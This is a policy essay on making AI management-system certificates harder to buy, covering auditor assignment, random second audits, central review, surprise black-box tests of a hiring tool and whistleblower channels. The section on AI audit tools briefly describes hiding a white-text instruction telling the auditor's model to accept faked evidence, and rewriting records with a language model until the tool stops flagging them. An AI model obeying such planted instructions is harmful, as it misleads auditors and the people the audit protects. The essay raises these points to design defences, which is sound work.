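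Licensing AI auditors would achieve less than supporters hope if the licensing body checked only their qualifications. UKAS had accredited the BBA, but this did not lead anyone to examine the BBA's certificate for the Grenfell panels in detail until after the fire.

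## Safeguards that make a certificate hard to buy

A licence can keep unqualified auditors out, but it doesn't give a qualified one any reason to spend another day testing Oxbow's records. With the invented figures, a lenient audit of Oxbow is worth $2,600 to its certifier, with $2,000 from saved work and $600 from a better chance of keeping the client. A safeguard can reduce that gain, make the leniency more likely to be noticed, or increase the certifier's loss when it is. Other safeguards work on the client, such as those that make records harder to fake.

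### Auditors assigned and paid through a pool

Oxbow can't reward a lenient auditor with repeat business if somebody else picks the auditor. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Oxbow would apply to an office run by the accreditation body and pay a fixed fee based on how many AI systems it had and how risky they were. The office would choose a certifier at random from those whose auditors understand hiring tools, and pay it from the pooled fees. That certifier would audit Oxbow for one three-year cycle and then lose it as a client, whatever the audits had found.

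Assigning certifiers to clients removes only the $600, because a certifier can still skip work for a client it was assigned. Assignment has better evidence than any other safeguard, from the Gujarat experiment, but that experiment tested it only in combination with back-checks and a bonus for accuracy. The car, aerospace, payment card and US defence schemes described below all let the client hire its own auditor.

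A fixed fee also ends price competition, so some clients would pay more than they do now. More seriously, assigning certifiers to clients removes the reward for good work as well as the reward for leniency. A certifier that has hired statisticians to examine hiring tools would get no more clients than one that barely meets the minimum. The office could correct for this by giving more work to certifiers whose findings hold up under later checks. The office also needs enough certifiers to draw from, and few are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 so far.

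### Second audits at random

Suppose the accreditation body sends a second team to one certified client in ten, chosen at random, and that a second audit always detects leniency in the first. The chance of detection rises from 1% to about 10%, and the loss needed to deter a lenient audit falls from $260,000 to $26,000. Perfect detection is a generous assumption. If the second team caught only half of the lenient audits it checked, the loss would have to be $52,000. Many certifiers could pay even that, whereas the threat of losing $260,000 does little to deter a small certifier that doesn't have the money.

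At Oxbow, the second team would draw its own sample of records from the period the first auditor covered. It would also repeat the bias test on the version of the hiring tool in use then, and check that somebody had approved each release. It would not review how the first auditor graded nonconformities, since honest auditors disagree about that.

Even on matters of fact, one mismatch proves little. If 5% of Oxbow's records are false, an honest auditor who checks 20 at random has a 36% chance of seeing only genuine ones. The chance that an honest auditor would miss the same kind of problem at five clients in a row is under 1%. Penalties should therefore require a pattern across clients, unless the second team finds something that bad luck can't explain, such as a visit that never took place.

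Second audits needn't cost much. If a two-day check cost $4,000, spreading it over ten clients would add $400 to each client's bill. Clients may fairly complain about losing two days of work because somebody distrusts their certifier. The second team should work for the accreditation body or a public authority, because a rival certifier might exaggerate faults to win the client, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment.

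### Buyers who watch the certifiers

Buyers in the car industry help supervise certification. Carmakers and industry associations make up the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), which owns the industry's quality standard, IATF 16949. VDA QMC's *IATF* lists 18 members and five offices that oversee certifiers. According to TÜV NORD CERT's *Description of the Certification Procedure IATF 16949:2016*, a client must let the IATF watch an audit and must let the certifier give the IATF its final report. The bank that buys from Oxbow normally has no right to watch the audit or receive the final report.

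Carmakers also know which suppliers deliver bad parts, and the IATF's current rules require auditors to use that knowledge, so tidy records won't help a supplier much if its parts keep failing. Quality Magazine reports that auditors must review the carmakers' scorecards on a supplier and then look into the processes behind any poor results.

When a supplier falls to "red" status, the certifier must conduct a special audit. IAOB (2024), the American oversight office, recommends that the audit last at least one day. If the problem is manufacturing quality, the auditor must spend at least 30% of that time in manufacturing. Suppliers that still can't fix the problem after six months may get coaching, and NSF's *IAOB New Complaint Management System Overview* says the oversight office pays for the first week.

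The International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG) also oversees the accreditation bodies. Its *General Guideline to Conduct Oversight Activities* (2023) lists separate check sheets for visiting an accreditation body's office, observing its assessors, and doing the same at a certifier. ANAB describes joint assessments that include approved assessors from IAQG member companies. These assessors must declare conflicts of interest under the 2016 edition of the oversight standard, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 9104-002:2016* (2016). BSI's clients in this scheme must admit regulators, industry assessors and customers' representatives as observers. They must also let customers see the audit results unless they have a good business reason to refuse, such as keeping secrets from a competitor.

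These schemes show that certifiers and clients will accept close supervision when the clients' largest customers insist on it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison showing that the resulting certificates are more reliable than ordinary ISO 9001 certificates. The schemes also take up staff time at the member companies, which presumably think it worthwhile because a bad part can stop a production line.

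A few large banks and employers could set up a similar group for AI certificates, pool their complaints about hiring tools and send observers to audits. But a biased hiring tool mainly harms applicants, not the employer that buys it, while a carmaker suffers directly when a supplier's brakes fail. An employer may never notice the bias and might not mind a lenient audit, so the group would need members who speak for applicants.

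### Central review of every report

HITRUST, an American company that began by certifying data security in healthcare, issues its certificates itself rather than letting assessors do it (HITRUST, 2026). The client hires an approved assessor, who sends the completed assessment to HITRUST. HITRUST runs more than 220 automated checks on it, and a reviewer then examines the testing behind a sample of the requirements before HITRUST decides whether to issue a certificate.

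The company reports that it sent back 14.2% of submissions at the first check in 2025. About 16% of its reviewers' queries were about requirements that the assessor had marked as not applicable, and another 15% were about the scope. It makes sense to check both, because leaving things out is the easiest way for Oxbow to shorten an audit.

The share of assessments with problems serious enough for an escalated review fell from 11.8% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2025. HITRUST attributes the drop to better quality. Assessors may also have learned to write reports that pass, or reviewers may have become less strict. The figures are consistent with all three explanations.

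HITRUST's best-known claim is that 99.62% of certified environments reported no breach in 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with surveys finding that over 40% of companies have had one. HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified part of a company and relies partly on clients to report them, though it also searches public sources. At least one of the surveys, from the British government, covers whole businesses and counts attacks as well as breaches. Companies that choose a demanding certificate probably also had better security to begin with.

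The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards, checks a selection of its assessors' work. SC Magazine's *PCI Council revokes company's QSA status* described a quality programme, begun in 2008, under which assessors had to submit redacted reports. The council reviewed the reports and the evidence to make sure that assessors weren't "rubber-stamping". Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement*, assessors that fall short go into remediation, a period in which they have to improve. In August 2011 the council revoked the status of a firm called CSO, which hadn't corrected its faults to the council's satisfaction, according to Dark Reading's *PCI QSA Status Revocation A Shot Across The Bow For QSAs*. This shows that the council is willing to revoke an assessor's status, but one revocation from 2011 is little evidence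 of how well it detects poor work today.

A central reviewer of ISO/IEC 42001 reports could quickly spot that Oxbow had tested its hiring tool on only 400 applications. The reviewer could also compare hundreds of impact assessments and find copied ones. HITRUST already sells an AI security certificate with up to 44 extra requirements, but it doesn't cover whether AI systems treat applicants fairly.

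Central review adds a wait, though HITRUST promises to finish its part within 30 days for its smallest certificate. Reviewers read what the assessor wrote, so they will catch a careless assessor much more often than one who invents convincing tests, and adding more reviewers wouldn't change that. HITRUST also earns money from the certificates it reviews, so somebody else needs to check whether it is too lenient.

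### Surprise tests of the model in use

A certifier could test Oxbow's hiring tool without visiting Oxbow. The certification contract would let testers open an ordinary employer account whenever they liked and submit pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Oxbow would have no chance to prepare, and the testers would see the version that employers use. The test of 10,000 pairs described earlier costs $200, so running it every month would cost $2,400 a year.

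Surprise visits seem to help most when they involve measuring something, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Unannounced audits of supplier factories found barely more violations than announced ones. Neither result comes from AI audits, but testing a hiring tool is much more like measuring waste water than reading a factory's files, so surprise may help there too.

Oxbow could notice that a new account is submitting thousands of nearly identical applications, suspect a test, and send them to a more carefully tuned model. Testers can make this harder by spreading the applications over several accounts and many weeks, and by comparing their results with those of real employers who agree to share theirs. Customers have no access to a developer's unreleased model, so testers need the developer's permission to test it. They can do so unannounced only if the developer has agreed to that in advance.

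The management system audit remains useful because it asks whether Oxbow looks for harms that such a test doesn't cover.

### Publishing more than the certificate

The bank could judge Oxbow's certificate better if it knew how the auditor had reached the result. A one-page public summary could give:

- the scope, with the AI systems and model versions covered and any products left out;
- the number of audit days, on site and remote;
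- how many records the auditor checked for the main controls, and who picked them;
- the tests of each AI system, with sample sizes and results;
- the subject of each major nonconformity and the date the client corrected it.

A customer of Oxbow's expenses app would see at once that nobody had audited it. The bank would see if one certifier regularly spent 3.5 days where others spent five, and could ask for a different certifier. Certifiers would gain something from being thorough, which they hardly do when every certificate looks the same.

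Publishing the audit results has to be a condition of every certificate, because otherwise clients with poor results will withhold them. Under New York's hiring law, for example, few employers published a bias audit. Some audits already involve more disclosure than a certificate. Aerospace customers have a right to see audit results, and SOC 2 clients receive a report. Without those reports, the repeated sentences in the Delve leak would never have come to light.

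Printing the summary costs almost nothing, but Oxbow's staff might stop telling the auditor about problems that would appear in public. Some weaknesses are also dangerous to reveal. Naming only the subject of a finding, and only after the client has corrected it, would address most of these risks. However, an auditor who wants to spare a client embarrassment could still downgrade a major nonconformity to a minor one.

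### Keeping advisers and platforms away from the auditor

ISO's rules already forbid certifiers from advising their own clients. The US defence department wrote stricter rules for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars people from assessing an organisation they have advised within the past three years, compared with the usual two under ISO/IEC 17021-1. CMMC has a single accreditation body, so assessors can't choose a more lenient one. Employees and directors who leave that body must stay out of the CMMC scheme for a year.

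The companies that assess contractors must also pass a security assessment by a government team. Under eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, they send at least two assessors to each client, and another qualified person who wasn't on the team reviews the work. They file their reports in a government system. For six years, they keep their working papers and a record of the organisations they have advised, so an investigator could check for a conflict of interest long after the assessment.

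An AI certificate would need one more rule, because neither ban deals directly with compliance platforms. A platform could still supply Oxbow's policies and collect its evidence, but it shouldn't choose the auditor, take a fee for recommending one or write any part of the auditor's tests and conclusions. This rule would prohibit the practices that former customers accuse Delve of.

Research links auditors' leniency to the chance of selling the client other services, but nobody has tested what banning such sales achieves. Certificate mills ignore the existing ban. Under a stricter one, small firms would lose the convenience of buying everything from one supplier and would have to find their own auditor, so the accreditation body should publish a list of auditors with their prices.

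### Reports from auditors and staff

When an office manager fills in a year of access reviews over a weekend, several colleagues usually know. Suppose five people at Oxbow know that the records are false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10%, about as much as auditing one client in ten a second time. The 2% is a guess, and people who share an office tend to keep quiet together. Still, a small rise in each person's willingness to speak would make a large difference.

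The best-known law of this kind is the US False Claims Act, under which the government can recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In the year to September 2025, they filed 1,297 such suits, while the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. These figures cover every kind of fraud against the government, and many of the suits may fail, but they suggest that insiders bring cases the government wouldn't have found alone, at least when they can expect a reward.

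The CMMC programme office must investigate signs that a contractor doesn't deserve its certificate. Under the eCFR, these signs can include reports from an assessor or others who know the contractor. The accreditation body must tell the department within 72 hours about any new investigation of misconduct.

For an AI certificate, the public summary could include an address at the accreditation body for reporting misconduct. Oxbow's engineers could report a made-up bias test, and the certifier's auditors could report a manager who told them to finish in half the time. If only three engineers work on the hiring tool, Oxbow will guess who wrote, even if they were promised anonymity. Contracts would therefore also forbid Oxbow and the certifier from punishing people who report, though a law would protect them better.

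Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. The accreditation body can limit the damage by using a report only as a reason for a second audit. It needs staff for this, because it has to look into the reports itself rather than pass them back to the certifier.

### Liability and penalties

Contractors can also be held liable under the False Claims Act without an outside audit. On 13 July 2026 the defence department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors. They went back to assessing themselves, but according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), the Justice Department puts particular emphasis on contractors who knowingly misstate their cybersecurity.

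This threat doesn't seem to have made the scores reliable. Poireault (2026) reported in August, in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, that contractors doubted their own self-assessments even as the scores reached a record high. Eric Rockwell, who runs a CMMC assessment company, told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that before the scheme "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". Rockwell loses business from the suspension and is surely exaggerating, but the contractors' doubts also suggest that the scores are unreliable. The law punishes people who know that a claim is false or recklessly ignore the truth, so it does little about honest overconfidence.

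It also applies only where federal money is involved. If Oxbow sells to a private bank, the bank has no contract with the certifier and needs another way to hold it responsible. The certifier could promise in the certificate to compensate named customers, up to a fixed amount, if it reported work it hadn't done. The accreditation body could also fine the certifier, which would take much less time than getting a court judgment.

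Certifiers would probably respond to heavy liability by refusing risky clients, who most need an audit, and by filling their reports with disclaimers. Limiting liability to false statements about the audit avoids much of this. A certifier that truthfully reported testing 20 records would owe nothing if thieves later copied Oxbow's data.

Fines also spare a certifier's honest clients the kind of doubt that the withdrawal of accreditation caused in Dubai.

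### AI tools that read every record

An auditor samples a few records, but an AI tool can read them all. Oxbow has 5,000 records of calls to employees about new bank details, and 250 of them are false. Suppose a tool compares each record with the phone company's list of calls, catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag 320 records, 225 of which are false. An auditor who follows up ten of the flagged records is almost certain to find a false one, compared with a 40% chance if the ten are picked at random from all 5,000.

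Such tools also make leniency less tempting to certifiers. If they cut the cost of the work a certifier might skip, from $2,000 to $500, the gain from leniency falls from $2,600 to $1,100. At a 1% chance of detection, the loss needed to deter leniency falls from $260,000 to $110,000.

However, clients will learn to write evidence that passes the tool. Oxbow could check its invented access reviews with similar software, have a language model rewrite whatever looks suspicious, and repeat until no warnings remain. It could also hide an instruction to the auditor's model to accept the evidence, using white text on a white page of a policy document. Even an honest scheme can help clients cheat by accident. HITRUST's automated checks show assessors, before they submit, which data caused a warning and how to correct it. Most assessors will use this to fix real mistakes, but a dishonest one can use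 it to find out which entry to change to avoid the warning.

The example works only because Oxbow can't easily change the phone company's list. A tool that reads only Oxbow's own documents tests only how consistent they are with each other. The auditor should therefore get the outside records directly from whoever holds them, plant some false records to see whether the tool detects them, and still ask staff what they did.

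Full access also creates a privacy risk, because payroll records contain personal data about thousands of people who never agreed to an audit. Running the tool inside Oxbow's own systems would reduce the risk of a leak. Certifiers might also use the tool as an excuse to skip interviews, and a lenient certifier could set it to flag almost nothing. An accreditation body could catch such a setting by running its own copy on the same records, which would make second audits much cheaper. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing such tools with ordinary auditors on management system audits.

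### Whether only large firms would survive

Strict rules can drive small firms out, and CMMC was recently suspended on that argument. The Department of War said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the programme had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. It also ordered officials to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). By September it had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). People who find a rule expensive are the most likely to respond, so these responses aren't a representative sample of contractors.

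The Pentagon's CMMC programme also had far too few assessors. About 80,000 companies were expected to need an outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*), but there were only around 100 assessment organisations (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*), or about 800 companies for each. In late October, the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

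Much of the expense would remain without any audit, because contractors that handle the more sensitive information still have to meet 110 security requirements. The suspension removed only the outside check. The rule against assessing a former client or the duty to keep records can account for only a small part of the expense. But the case shows that a government can abandon outside checks altogether if it makes them compulsory before there are enough people to do them.

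Certifiers face a similar problem. Large ones already have an advantage in Strausz's model, and insurance, background checks and record-keeping cost a firm of five people more per audit than a firm of 5,000. But some of the safeguards help small certifiers. A certifier that is assigned clients by lot needs no sales department, and if second audits are frequent, fines that a small firm can survive can be enough to deter leniency.

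For small clients, the requirements can vary with the risk. HITRUST's entry certificate has 43 requirements, while its most demanding one averaged 387 in 2025. About two thirds of its new customers chose the entry certificate. HITRUST also lets clients reuse the results of a cloud provider's assessment, and says assessors spend about 11% fewer hours when they do. A small firm's AI can still affect many people, so Oxbow's hiring tool needs a proper test even if only a few engineers run it. Each test costs $200, which makes it one of the cheaper parts of the audit.

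Some small firms would still decide that a strict certificate isn't worth the money. If the certificate is voluntary, they can show buyers the result of an outside product test instead. Buyers would learn more from that than from an unearned certificate.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by the strength of their evidence, strongest first. All of the evidence comes from outside AI certification.

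| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned, pool-paid auditors with random second checks | Gujarat experiment, with about 80% fewer false passes | Tested only as a package, on pollution |
| Unannounced direct tests | Gujarat's back-checks; restaurant inspections | Unannounced factory audits found little more |
| Separating advice from auditing | Studies that link leniency to other sales | No test of a ban |
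| Central review and oversight by buyers | HITRUST's own figures; a PCI revocation | No independent comparison |
| Protected reporting | Number of whistleblower suits | Covers all fraud, and not every suit succeeds |
| Liability and penalties | Court cases and fines | No comparison of certifiers with and without them |
| Published findings | Copied text found in leaked SOC 2 reports | One disputed case; few employers published in New York |
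| AI tools that read every record | Arithmetic | No published trial |

A scheme may have reasons besides strength of evidence to choose a safeguard. Publishing findings ranks near the bottom on evidence, but it costs so little that a scheme can adopt it without waiting for a study. Assignment ranks at the top, but a voluntary scheme that imposed it might lose its clients to unaccredited certifiers.

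A voluntary AI certificate should therefore leave the choice of certifier to the client and concentrate on making leniency visible. At a minimum:

- The certifier publishes the one-page summary for every certificate.
- Nobody who advised the client or sold it a platform chooses the auditor or writes the auditor's findings.
- The accreditation body audits a random tenth of clients again, responds to staff reports with extra checks, and fines or suspends certifiers that show a pattern of missed problems.
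- A client that uses the certificate to advertise an AI product also publishes the result of an outside test of that product.

When a law relies on the audit, the people it protects can't choose another supplier, and the audited company can't walk away. That justifies stricter rules. In addition to the points above:

- A public authority approves the auditors, assigns them and pays them from a levy on the audited companies.
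- Auditors may test the deployed system without notice, and have agreed access to important models that the company uses only internally.
- The law protects employees and auditors who report false evidence.
- The authority can fine an auditor or bar it from further work, instead of acting only against the audited company.

Auditors will be hardest to assign to the largest AI developers, because perhaps a handful of organisations can evaluate their models and some have close ties to the companies. The authority could let a developer object to one auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor, and then draw from the rest. It should also phase in the duty, starting with the riskiest systems, so that the number of auditors can grow before the number of audits does.
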